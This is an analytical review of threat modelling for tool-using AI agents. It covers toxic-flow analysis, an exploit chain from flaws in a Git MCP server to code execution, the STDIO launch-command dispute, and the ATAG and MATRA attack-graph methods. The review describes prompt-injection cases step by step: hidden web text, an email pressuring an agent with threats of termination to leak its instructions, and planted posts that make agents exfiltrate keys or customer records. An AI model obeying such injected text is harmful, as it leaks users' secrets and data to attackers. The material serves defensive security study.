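Invariant argues that a security analysis has to consider every possible combination of tools, because the model chooses which ones to use only at run time. For an agent with 20 tools, that makes 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Labels reduce the work. If five of the tools bring in untrusted text, four others read private data and three more can send data out, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 three-step flows to examine. At least one flow exists whenever each group contains a tool. This shortcut assumes a form of monotonicity, in which text from an early call stays in the context and can influence any later call.

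The GitHub demonstration also shows why tools are hard to label. A tool that reads files from a repository handles sensitive data if the repository is private and untrusted data if strangers can contribute to it. The tool that opens pull requests is an exit to the public only if the repository is public. If the labels belong to the tools, an analyst has to label each tool for the worst case, and the program will then raise false alarms for a company whose repositories are all private and closed to outsiders. Avoiding these alarms requires labelling the repository named in each call. Invariant's one-repository rule does check those names, but they aren't available to a scan of the tool list before the agent runs.

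Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains why older checks miss these flows. Filters inspect one prompt or response at a time, code scanners examine how a programmer wrote each tool, and access reviews confirm that each tool has a legitimate purpose. A set of tools can pass all three checks and still be dangerous in combination. The argument is sound, but Invariant's announcement does not include the number of real flows the preview found or the number of false warnings. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks called the technique "emerging" and rated it "Assess", its category for ideas worth exploring. Researchers have since examined 12,230 tools to learn how common such combinations are.

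### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` is an official example of how to build an MCP server for Git, and people also use it unmodified. It lets an agent view a repository's history, compare versions and save changes. The `--repository` setting is meant to confine the server to one repository. Researchers at Cyata, a company that sells security software for agents, read the code and found three errors, which *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes in detail. The press reported them in January 2026. To exploit any of them, an attacker needs only a prompt injection, for example in a web page or a project's documentation, that makes the agent send the server a harmful request.

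- CVE-2025-68145 (the number is the flaw's entry in a public catalogue) was a missing check. The server never compared the folder named in a call with the `--repository` setting, so an attacker could reach any repository on the machine.
- CVE-2025-68143 was in `git_init`, the tool that creates repositories, which accepted any folder. Together with the missing check, it let an attacker turn a folder of login keys into a repository and read the files into the model's context. An attacker could also make a file disappear from its folder, although Git kept a copy in its records.
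- CVE-2025-68144 was in `git_diff`, the tool that compares versions. The server passed the agent's text to Git's command line unchecked, so an attacker could supply an option where the tool expected the name of a version. One such option makes Git write the result of the comparison, which is usually empty, over a file of the attacker's choice. The Hacker News (2026) reported the same fault in `git_checkout`, the tool that switches between versions.

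None of these errors sends anything to the attacker. The data the Git server reads goes into the model's context, and leaking it would require a way to send it out, such as the office assistant's email tool.

The consequences were worse when the same agent also had Anthropic's filesystem server, which can write files, because the attacker could then run their own program on the user's machine. Cyata's researchers first considered planting a hook, a script that Git runs at certain moments. But Git runs a hook only if the file is marked as executable, and neither the filesystem server nor the code editors set that mark. The researchers then found that this restriction doesn't apply to Git's filters, which are commands named in a repository's configuration that Git runs on files when somebody adds them to the next saved version.

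| Step | Preconditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inject instructions | The attacker can edit something that the agent reads, and the model complies | The attacker can influence the agent's tool calls |
| Create a repository | Influence over the calls, and a Git server with the `git_init` flaw | A repository in a folder that the attacker chose |
| Plant a filter | That repository, and a filesystem server or editor that can write to its folder | A configuration that names the attacker's program |
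| Add a file | The planted filter, and a Git server that accepts calls for that folder | The attacker's program runs with the Git server's privileges |

If the user has confined the server to another repository, the last step depends on the missing folder check. The chain does not use the `git_diff` flaw. A code editor that can write files could replace the filesystem server, and Cyata reported that most set-ups at the time had one or the other.

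This was hard to foresee from the severity scores. On version 4 of the usual ten-point scale, OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) rates the missing folder check 6.4, and Intruder, a company that tracks flaws, lists 6.3 for the `git_diff` error, both of which count as medium. The scores rate each flaw separately, a practice that attack graphs were meant to correct.

Cyata reported the missing check and the unrestricted `git_init` to Anthropic on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, with no promise of a fix. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report, which added the `git_diff` flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. It accepted the two flaws from the first report only after Cyata had shown how they could lead to code execution.

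Published accounts differ on which versions are safe. NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, the United States government's record, lists the `git_init` flaw in versions before 2025.9.25. OSV gives 2025.12.17 as the first safe version for the folder check, and Intruder's entry recommends the same version for the `git_diff` flaw "when it is released". Cyata and The Hacker News give 2025.12.18. Most likely, the maintainers dealt with `git_init` in September, and the records that give 2025.12.17 were written before a planned release whose number then moved by a day. Version 2025.12.18 or later, which Cyata recommends, is safe according to all of these sources.

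### A missing check and a set of permissions

The Git chain fits a network attack graph almost unchanged. A simplified rule for it, in the style of MulVAL but with some invented names, looks like this:

```
execCode(Attacker, Laptop, User) :-
    steersAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    hasServer(Agent, gitServer, Laptop, User),
    vulExists(gitServer, uncheckedInit),
    hasServer(Agent, fileServer, Laptop, User).
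```

The GitHub attack needs a different kind of rule:

```
canRead(Attacker, Secret) :-
    steersAgent(Attacker, Agent),
    mayRead(Agent, Secret),
    mayWrite(Agent, Place),
    isPublic(Place).
```

The rule for the Git server includes `vulExists`, the sort of fact that MulVAL takes from a scanner. Once the user installs the patch, that fact is false and the rule no longer applies. The GitHub rule involves no software vulnerability. It consists of permissions, like an identity graph, so the owner can break the path only by removing one of the agent's current permissions.

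The patch also leaves a similar attack path open. If the filesystem server can write to the configuration of an existing repository, an attacker does not appear to need `git_init`. The remaining steps would be permitted actions, as in the GitHub attack. Cyata advises users to check which servers run together. An administrator could also keep the filesystem server out of the folders where Git stores its configuration.

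Both rules begin with `steersAgent`, which a prompt injection supplies. The comparison with networks is weakest here because the model may not comply. The Git chain needs the model to obey a stranger's text and then make several calls in the right order. Cyata showed that the servers would carry out those calls but did not measure how often a model would make them. Estimating the chain's chance of success by multiplying a separate probability for each call would probably be wrong, because a model that has followed the stranger's instruction at the first call is more likely to follow it at the next.

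### The dispute over launch commands

In April 2026, a third finding led to a public argument about who should guard such a boundary. It concerned STDIO (standard input and output), the channels through which programs on one computer exchange text. To use a local tool server over STDIO, the host starts the server itself with a command from its configuration. MCP's software kits run this command as given. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the host receives an error, but only after the command has run. Anyone who can set the command can therefore run a program with the host's privileges.

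OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's design. OX's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained at least ten catalogue entries for flaws in individual products. They estimated the wider exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The results on the six platforms are strong evidence that the attack works in practice, but the download figure measures only how widely the code has spread. A copy is dangerous only if someone untrusted can influence the launch command.

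OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways this happens. Some web applications let visitors type in a launch command, sometimes without logging in. Others hid the STDIO option from the page but still accepted it from anyone who altered the request to the server. Attackers can also use prompt injection to make a coding assistant edit the file that holds the launch commands. In the editor Windsurf, the edit took effect without the user's approval. OX called this attack "zero-click", but its technical companion to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the victim first copying a prompt from the attacker's website. OX found that Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants asked for at least one approval, though the user might not know what the new configuration contained.

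Anthropic's best-known reply, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, was that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answers the complaint about coding assistants but doesn't apply to a web form, where the attacker types the command and no user is asked to approve a file change. In another reply, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic said that launching a command was an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that the design was "a secure default".

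The case for Anthropic's position is that a function for starting programs has to start programs. A user who adds a tool server to their own laptop could have run the same command without MCP, so MCP gives them no new power. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly says that a malicious local server, once running, can already run any code because the user has started it, and warns that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox". On this view, the application's developer has to keep strangers away from the launch command, and the user has to refuse servers they don't trust. LangChain and FastMCP, which make software built on MCP, gave OX much the same answer. Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server in response to the report, also considered the finding narrower than its headline suggested.

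OX replied that "developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them cannot be expected to find the same danger one by one. A change to the official kits would reach them all. OX suggested that the kits either accept only commands from a fixed list or require developers to set a flag with an alarming name before their program could run anything else. The flag seems easier to defend because setting it would alert a careless developer that text from a web form was about to become a command, although it would not stop a determined one.

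The strongest evidence in the dispute comes from Flowise, a tool for building agents. Flowise had done what Anthropic asks of developers and allowed only certain launch commands, but OX got past the restriction in one step because one of the permitted programs has an option for running other programs. This weakens both the claim that developers can manage the problem themselves and OX's own proposal for a list of safe commands. Such a list would fail in the same way unless it also specified the exact arguments for each command. A list that specified both would be much safer, but users could then add only servers already on the list.

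By then Anthropic also no longer had sole control of MCP. It had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic responded to OX with new advice to use STDIO connections with caution, but it did not change the code.

An analyst can draw the graph without settling who is to blame. The launch configuration gets its own node, with an edge from everyone who can change it. If only the laptop's owner can change it, that edge crosses no trust boundary. If a web form can change it, the application's developer has to block that edge, because the official kits will run any command they receive. If the agent can edit the file, so can a prompt injection, and only the user's approval can stop it. That approval should count as a cut only when the host shows the user the exact command and the user knows enough to refuse it.

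## ATAG and MATRA: models of agent systems built by hand

The rules for the GitHub and Git attacks each describe a single agent. Many applications divide the work among several agents, and each agent's output becomes part of the next one's input, so a stranger's text can pass through all of them. In June 2025 Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to such applications with ATAG (AI-Agent Application Threat Assessment with Attack Graphs). Their preprint covers two applications. The peer-reviewed version, listed in the *Full Program* (2026) of AsiaCCS, a computer security conference, covers three. In May 2026 another group published MATRA, which starts from the harm a company fears and works back to the places where an attacker could begin. Both methods need a person to describe the system and judge what an attacker could do at each point.

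### How ATAG describes an application

The simpler of the preprint's two applications is a trip planner with three agents. The city-selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from a user's request, such as one for five days in Palermo. The travel-research agent searches the web for hotels, sights and restaurants, and the itinerary agent turns the findings into a plan. Gandhi and colleagues built the planner with crewAI, a toolkit for assembling teams of agents, and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

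| Fact | Meaning | In the trip planner |
|---|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | The agent takes the user's request | City selection |
| `outputAgent` | The agent delivers the final result | Itinerary |
| `hacl` | One agent can pass data to another | City selection to research, research to itinerary |
| `externalInteraction` | The agent exchanges data with the outside world | Research, with the internet |
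| `llmEngine` | The model that the agent runs on | GPT-4o-mini for all three |
| `missingGuardrail` | The agent lacks a particular safeguard | City selection does not clean its input |
| `vulExists` | A particular attack works on the model | Three attacks on GPT-4o-mini |

In MulVAL, `hacl` stands for a connection that a firewall allows. ATAG reuses it for a direct interaction between two agents and adds `dataFlow` for an indirect one. The analyst describes the agents and channels, and a program then looks up each agent's model in a database of known attacks and writes the `vulExists` facts.

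These facts attach a weakness to a language model, whereas MulVAL attaches a flaw to a program on a particular machine. After one successful attack on GPT-4o-mini, ATAG therefore treats every agent that runs on it as vulnerable, whatever the agent's instructions and tools. ATAG also treats each safeguard as either absent or fully effective. If an agent cleans its input, for example, ATAG treats prompt injection as impossible, although filters usually stop only some injections.

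### The trip planner, rule by rule

In the demonstration, the request for a trip to Palermo contains an extra instruction to prefer a certain blog, which the attacker runs. The city-selection agent passes this on with the dates and interests. The research agent visits the blog, where white text on a white background recommends a bar and gives its coordinates. The itinerary agent adds the bar to the plan, so the attacker has chosen where the traveller will go. (The coordinates in the preprint are in the Austrian Alps, about 1,000 kilometres north of Palermo, so this particular traveller might notice.)

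ATAG derives the attack with three rules. With shorter names and without the details that don't affect the reasoning, they look like this:

```
promptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousLink).

excessiveAgency(Agent) :-
    promptInjection(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent),
    externalInteraction(Agent, internet),
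    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousVisit).

misinformation(Agent) :-
    excessiveAgency(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent),
    outputAgent(Agent),
    llmEngine(Agent, Model),
    vulExists(Model, maliciousContent).
```

1. The city-selection agent takes the user's request and does not clean it, and GPT-4o-mini will accept a planted link. The agent is therefore open to prompt injection.
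2. The research agent receives data from the city-selection agent and can reach the internet, and its model will visit the planted address. ATAG calls this excessive agency, meaning that an agent does more than its task requires.
3. The itinerary agent receives the research and delivers the final plan, and its model will repeat what the page contained. The result is misinformation.

The finished graph has 18 nodes: three goals, three uses of rules and twelve facts. It contains only one attack path, which depends on all twelve facts, so removing any one of them would block the attack. The developer could most obviously do this by adding the missing safeguard, which is to sanitise the requests that reach the city-selection agent.

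The planner would still be vulnerable, because the research agent reads pages from the open web. An attacker could get a malicious page into ordinary search results without touching the user's request. ATAG's rules can't derive this simpler attack, because they allow excessive agency only after someone has injected the previous agent. They also leave out how the attacker's words got into the user's request. MulVAL's example includes a fact that places the attacker on the internet and a rule for what the attacker can reach from there. ATAG has no such fact, so it treats any agent that takes requests as an entry point, but not an agent that only reads web pages.

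The rules also depend on the number of agents. If the developer inserts a translator between the research agent and the itinerary agent, the attack disappears from the graph. The translator doesn't use the internet, so under the rules it can't have excessive agency, and the itinerary agent no longer meets the conditions for misinformation. Yet the translator would probably still translate the attacker's recommendation.

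MulVAL avoids this problem with its stepping-stone rule, which can apply any number of times. ATAG could do the same with a rule like this one, which is not in the preprint:

```
carriesAttackerText(Agent) :-
    carriesAttackerText(Previous),
    hacl(Previous, Agent).
```

Another rule would start the chain at any agent that reads outside material. Together, the rules would cover the poisoned search result and teams of any size. They would also raise some false alarms, because an agent that only reduces a web page to a number, for example, may pass on nothing the attacker can use.

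### The email responder

The second application answers email. An orchestrator takes a request such as "Handle today's emails" and delegates the work to four other agents. The fetcher retrieves the messages, the categoriser sorts them by type, the prioritiser ranks them by urgency, and the drafter writes and sends the replies. The drafter can also search the mailbox.

The attacker first sends test messages, notices that only some get a reply, and guesses that a filter sits in front of the component that writes the replies. The next email threatens the agent with termination unless it includes its instructions in its output, and the categoriser complies. The drafter, whose instructions forbid it to alter the content, mails the result to the attacker. The attacker then sends a request, made to look like an urgent work task, for recent emails marked as sensitive or confidential. The drafter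 searches the mailbox and replies with the subjects, senders and opening words of those emails.

ATAG's graph of this attack starts with a prompt injection at the orchestrator. The fetcher then retrieves the malicious mail, the categoriser miscategorises it under pressure, and the drafter leaks internal instructions and then the data.

That starting point doesn't match the attack. The orchestrator's input comes from the mailbox's owner, while the attacker's text arrives in an email that the fetcher retrieves. The graph puts the injection before the fetch, but in the attack the fetch has to come first. This mistake could mislead someone who uses the graph to choose a defence. In the graph, every later step depends on the injection at the orchestrator, so cleaning the orchestrator's input removes every attack path. But if that safeguard inspects only the owner's request, it will check "Handle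 today's emails" for malicious instructions and let the attacker's message through.

The rule for the data leak has a similar fault. It applies only if the drafter can also be made to leak instructions, because the attacker in the demonstration first obtained the categoriser's instructions. If a developer kept the instructions secret, the graph would no longer show the data leak. But the instructions only helped the attacker plan, and someone who guessed well could send the last email without them.

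The preprint also shows how easy it is to make mistakes in a hand-written model. It spells the research agent's name differently in the facts about channels and the facts about the internet, so Datalog treats the two spellings as different agents. The email facts do not specify a model for the categoriser. With the facts as printed, MulVAL could not derive either graph. Gandhi and colleagues did produce both graphs, so their working files are presumably correct. But an analyst who made the same mistakes would get no error message, and the resulting graph would make the application look safer than it is.

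### What the two cases test

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated, which they count as validation. But they designed the attacks, wrote rules to describe them, and ran the rules on the same two applications. Some rules, such as the one for "stressful manipulation", which fits the attack that used a threat of termination, do little more than record a single attack. The two cases usefully show that MulVAL's language can express attacks on teams of agents, but they can't show that ATAG would find an attack its developers hadn't thought of.

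To test whether the rules can discover attack paths, researchers would fix them in advance, apply them to an unfamiliar application, and try every predicted path. Independent attackers would work on the same application, and researchers would compare the paths they found with the graph. A third application is a step towards this only if its rules were written before its attacks. The two cases do not support the claim in *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, that ATAG automates the discovery of multi-step paths from unstructured data, and Gandhi and colleagues call their own method "semi-automated".

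ATAG's rules are also less general than MulVAL's, so they would take more work to maintain. ATAG needs six rules for the email attack alone, and most of them would be of little use for a different kind of application.

### The vulnerability database

ATAG's database had 44 records of attacks on 37 versions of language models when the preprint appeared. Gandhi and colleagues took the records from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves. According to *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, the database's public description, each record describes an attack, the version of the model and the tools it had. The record classifies the attack with two standard catalogues, one from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, and the other, ATLAS, from the research organisation MITRE. It also gives the kind of harm, the attack success rate and a severity score.

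An attack, a technique and a model version together identify each record. If each record covers one version, most of the 37 versions have only one of the 44 records. All of the trip planner's agents use the same model, so its attack path needs three different records for that model. At most three of the 37 versions can have that many. A developer who replaced GPT-4o-mini with almost any other model in the database, or with one too new to be in it, would therefore see the attack path disappear. The graph would be empty because nobody had recorded the attacks, but it would look the same as the graph of a safe application.

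Two of the three source papers are about jailbreaks, which get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, who can type anything and try again. One sample record lists a success rate of about 95% for an attacker who refines the prompt using the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. Someone who hides a sentence in a web page gets no such feedback from the victim's agent, although they could practise on a copy of the model. The third paper, on an attack called Phantom, is closer to ATAG's purpose because the attacker plants a file in a collection of documents that the model searches. The record for one version of that attack lists a 64% success rate on a small Llama model.

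The severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the ten-point scale on which the Git server's flaws rated medium. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found that traditional scores barely vary between types of attack on a language model. Such similar scores can't help a defender decide what to fix first. OWASP has since proposed AIVSS, a separate scoring system for agents.

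### Scoring agents and paths

ATAG gives each agent a risk score by multiplying an estimate of impact by the success rate of the known attacks on its model. It estimates impact by counting the agent's links to other agents, but not its links to the outside world. In the published facts for the email responder, the categoriser has four links to other agents and the drafter has three. Since both run on the same model, the categoriser would get the higher score, even though the drafter is the one that can send the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

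To score an attack path, ATAG multiplies together the scores of the conditions that a rule requires and a score for the rule itself. If several rules lead to the same goal, it takes the highest result. The score of the final goal becomes the score of the path, and ATAG lists the riskiest paths first.

The preprint gives no score for any path or agent in either application. The database has a sample record for one of the attacks in the email case, but it lists the success rate as "NA". The formulas therefore remain untested, and Gandhi and colleagues do not report how many times they tried each attack or how often it worked.

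### When every agent runs on the same model

ATAG looks up each success rate separately, so multiplying the rates along a path assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful when one model runs every agent.

The success rates of the individual steps in a path do not determine how often the whole attack works. Suppose a path has three steps and each works 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the attack works with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. If they always succeed or fail together, because wording that works on one copy of the model also works on the others, the probability is 0.6.

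*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes this dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when agents' errors are independent and close to 1 when the agents nearly always err together. In a simple model, all the steps share one outcome with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. If each of three steps succeeds with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability

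ρp + (1 − ρ)p³.

With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.3 + 0.108 = 0.408, nearly twice the figure for independent steps.

The error can also make ATAG rank attack paths in the wrong order. A two-step attack through agents that really are independent, with a success rate of 0.6 at each step, succeeds with probability 0.36. ATAG would rank it above the three-step attack, which it would score at 0.216, although the three-step attack is more likely to work. A defender who followed this ranking and had time to block only one of them would block the less likely attack.

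Nobody seems to have measured ρ for a prompt injection that passes through a team of agents, but two papers offer evidence about ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model judged the same teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three copies were wrong 3.5 times as often as independence predicts for GPT-5.4-mini, and between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often for the Claude models. Much of this was because some teammates were hard for any model to judge. After allowing for that, the paper found no excess for GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku and an excess of 1.66 times for Claude Opus 5.5.

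*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, about twice as many as expected from how often pairs of models failed together. If attacks behave like those hard problems, using a different model for each agent would help less than one might hope.

The correlation could be weaker for a prompt injection than for a maths problem. The three agents in the trip planner have different instructions and see different text, and each has to make a different mistake for the attack to succeed. The city-selection agent might also shorten the request and drop the planted link. In the invented example, the true success rate is probably between 0.216 and 0.6, and running the whole attack many times would estimate it better than multiplying the rates for each step. A team could also record how often each step works after the previous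 one has worked, since the product of those rates is correct whatever the correlation.

### MATRA: from the harm to the entry point

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, adapted a standard guide to risk assessment from the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology. They use attack trees instead of logical rules, and the analysis has four stages:

1. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram from the system's documents, code and settings, and uses it to list the assets that need protection and the trust boundaries.
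2. The system's owner rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The ratings are Low, Moderate or High. The analyst turns the worst combinations into specific scenarios, such as a leak of customers' personal details from the database, and keeps only the attackers who have a motive and a way in.
3. The analyst puts each scenario at the top of an attack tree. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then techniques for each objective, and then vectors, which are the concrete ways to use a technique in this system. Public catalogues of attacks supply the techniques, and the data-flow diagram supplies the vectors.
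4. The analyst rates the likelihood of every vector and combines the ratings up the tree.

A vector's likelihood has two parts. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill the vector needs. Residual likelihood is the chance that the vector still works with existing controls in place. The analyst uses a table to combine the two.

| | Residual: Low | Residual: Moderate | Residual: High |
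|---|---|---|---|
| Capability fit: Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Capability fit: Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Capability fit: High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst gives each objective the highest rating of any of its vectors, assuming the attacker picks the easiest way, and then takes the lowest rating across objectives, because the attacker needs all of them. The final risk score runs from 1 to 9. When the impact is High, a Low likelihood gives 3 (Moderate risk), a Moderate likelihood gives 6 (High) and a High likelihood gives 9 (Very High).

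MATRA also covers accidents, which ATAG leaves out. An accident has no attacker, so instead of considering an attacker's skill, the analyst rates how likely the model is to make the mistake on its own.

### OpenClaw and the booking database

Van hamme and colleagues applied MATRA to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant in which one agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. They imagined a developer who runs a small online booking service alone. The developer instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. The agent can also query the live database of customers' details, bookings and invoices. OpenClaw's optional sandbox is off, as it is by default. They identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, and rated the impact of eight of the scenarios as High.

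In the most closely examined scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. It can do this by email, with a command that contacts a website, or by putting the data into the address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker's server before anyone clicks.

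Two more scenarios concern the same database. In the first, a competitor could plant an instruction on a web page that makes the agent pair every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the result would have 100 million rows, and the database would have little capacity left for customers. The second scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent writes a command that omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels every booking of that age, including paid ones.

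| Scenario and controls | Steering or misleading the model | Carrying out the harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak, default | High | High | Very High (9) |
| With a sandbox that has no network access | High | High | Very High (9) |
| With permitted recipients and cleaned replies as well | High | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Database overloaded, default | High | High | Very High (9) |
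| With limits on queries | High | Low | Moderate (3) |
| Bookings wrongly cancelled, default | Moderate | High | High (6) |
| With read-only access to the database | Moderate | Low | Moderate (3) |

The most useful result is in the second row, which shows that a sandbox without network access doesn't prevent the leak. OpenClaw runs only commands and file operations inside the sandbox. The email and Telegram functions run outside it, so they can still send the records to the attacker. Van hamme and colleagues found this by using the data-flow diagram to check where each tool runs. The sandbox doesn't help with the other two scenarios either, because the agent has to reach the database to do its work.

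The controls in the table limit what a misled agent can do, rather than making the model harder to fool. Van hamme and colleagues consider this the more reliable approach because no known defence rules out prompt injection. They also conclude that one control is rarely enough when data can leave by several routes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the same conclusion after studying attacks on agents built with crewAI and AutoGen, a similar toolkit.

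Some of these controls have drawbacks that the scores don't measure. Read-only access prevents the agent from cancelling the wrong bookings, but also from cancelling the ones the developer asked it to cancel. Van hamme and colleagues suggest having the database hold each change until a person confirms it. The agent could then still cancel bookings, but this would prevent the mistake only if the person noticed the missing word.

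### How far to trust the ratings

The fall from 9 to 3 is a change in the experts' ratings, as Van hamme and colleagues did not attack an OpenClaw installation or measure how often the controls worked. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and suggest calibrating them with results from security tests. Their argument about the sandbox does not depend on the scores, because it is based on which functions run inside the container.

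Two of the published scores depend on debatable choices. The first is the risk of 3 for the query that overloads the database, after query limits are added. The query is a single line, so a competitor of moderate ability should be able to write it easily, and the capability fit should be High. In the combination table, a High fit and a Low residual likelihood give Moderate, which would make the risk 6. The reported 3 follows only if the query takes great skill to produce. The second is the default risk of 6 for the wrongly cancelled bookings. The owner rated the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate, but the scenario uses High because MATRA takes the worst rating from any source, in this case a deliberate attack. With the rating for accidents, the default risk would be 4.

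MATRA's rule for combining objectives, which takes the lowest probability, is almost the opposite of ATAG's. For an attack with three steps that each have a probability of 0.6, it gives 0.6, which is correct if the steps succeed and fail together and too high otherwise. MATRA therefore never understates the chance that several necessary steps all succeed, but it ignores the added difficulty of a longer attack. For alternatives, it takes the highest probability. If an attacker has two independent ways out, each with a probability of 0.5, the chance that at least one works is 0.75, but MATRA gives 0.5. Van hamme and colleagues note that MATRA can underestimate the risk for this reason.

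Taking the highest rating also hides partial progress. The sandbox closes one of several vectors, but the score stays at 9 because the others remain open. A developer who saw only the score might conclude that the sandbox had achieved nothing and turn it off. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the feasible vectors together as well as at the easiest path.

### What each method asks of the analyst

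ATAG's published rules can mark the office assistant, which has web-fetch, file-reading and email tools, as open to prompt injection. They can't take the analysis further, because every later rule needs a second agent and this system has only one. The analyst would have to write new rules or treat each tool as if it were an agent.

With MATRA, the analyst could start from an outcome such as a salary list reaching a stranger. The attacker has to influence the model through the supplier's page or a document in the shared folder, and then get the list out by email or in the address of a web page that the agent fetches. These combinations give four vectors, all of which would probably rate High. Restricting the email tool to colleagues' addresses would not lower the score unless the developer also restricted the addresses that the web-fetch tool may contact.

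That result depends on the analyst remembering that a tool for fetching pages can also send data out. An analyst who forgot would restrict only the email tool and record a Moderate risk. Nothing in MATRA would reveal the omission, though the tree makes it easy to correct later because a newly discovered vector belongs under a particular objective. MulVAL's logical rules have an advantage here, because once someone has written a rule that any tool contacting an address chosen by the model can leak data, MulVAL applies it to every tool in every application.

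Changes to the system also take more work to model with MATRA. When a developer adds an agent to an application, an ATAG user adds a few facts and reruns the program, while a MATRA user has to review the trees by hand. MATRA also takes up the owner's time, since only the owner can judge what a day without bookings would cost. In return, the owner learns which attacks matter to the business, and ATAG's count of links between agents is a poor substitute for that. Van hamme and colleagues have tried MATRA only on a single agent and expect that it may need extending to follow an attack from one agent to another.

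An analyst could combine the methods, using MATRA to choose the harms and rate their impact, and general rules in the style of MulVAL to search for the paths. Someone would still have to write the rules. Stevanovic and Wachter had a language model draft theirs from descriptions in ordinary language, and left measuring the rules' accuracy to future work. Until someone measures it, a person has to check each drafted rule, because a mistake in one rule will affect every graph that uses it.

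## A census of 12,230 tools and the chains they can form

An analyst who uses ATAG or MATRA starts with one application and a known set of tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how many could be part of an attack path. They then built ten attacks from these tools and tried each one ten times. The counts imply tens of millions of possible attack paths, but the trials show that this number is a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

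### Honest servers, hostile text

This study's threat model assumes that no server is malicious. The attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any server, and cannot read or change the traffic between them. They can put text where the victim's agent will later read it, such as a forum post or a shared document, and they can receive data at an address they control. They do not need to know which files or servers the victim has. The damage is limited to what the host can already reach.

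The main example works like the attack through the supplier's web page. A post on a social network tells AI assistants to run a "routine diagnostic", which means reading the host's MCP configuration file and emailing it to the attacker. That file can contain the keys that give access to the user's online services. Zhao and colleagues call this a parasitic toolchain attack. It is a toxic flow in three stages, each of which needs a tool with a particular capability:

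- An external ingestion tool brings in text that an outsider may have written, as a web-fetch or search tool does.
- A privacy access tool reads private data, such as local files or chat histories.
- A network access tool sends or publishes text outside the user's computer, as an email tool does.

Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker supplies the server. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, tried three such attacks on five models and succeeded about 66% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues object that these attacks are hard to carry out because the user has to install the malicious server. Getting users to install one may be easier than they suppose. Song and colleagues got a test server accepted by three public listings, and the 20 people in their user study struggled to tell malicious servers from harmless ones. Still, honest servers are the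 better assumption for a census, because the attack paths it finds would remain even if the listings removed every malicious server.

### From 12,230 tools to 1,062

The census had four stages:

1. A program crawled two public listings, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and a list on GitHub called Awesome MCP Servers. It removed duplicates and kept only servers that a user can download and start with a single command.
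2. A test client started each server and asked for its list of tools.
3. A language model read each server's tool descriptions and schemas together and decided which of the three capabilities each tool had. Three people checked the decisions and settled disagreements by majority vote.
4. A program that imitates a keyboard and mouse tested the flagged tools in the code editor Cursor, with one request for each suspected capability. Where they could, the researchers planted fake secrets and test pages to see whether the tool really read or sent them. A language model assessed the logs, and three people checked its conclusions.

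The third stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. The fourth confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all tools. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of those in the census.

The test requests named the tool and asked for its ordinary function, so a file-reading tool was confirmed when it read a file. Confirmation therefore doesn't mean that a tool is faulty. The 8.7% measures how common certain useful functions are, and patching the tools would not reduce it.

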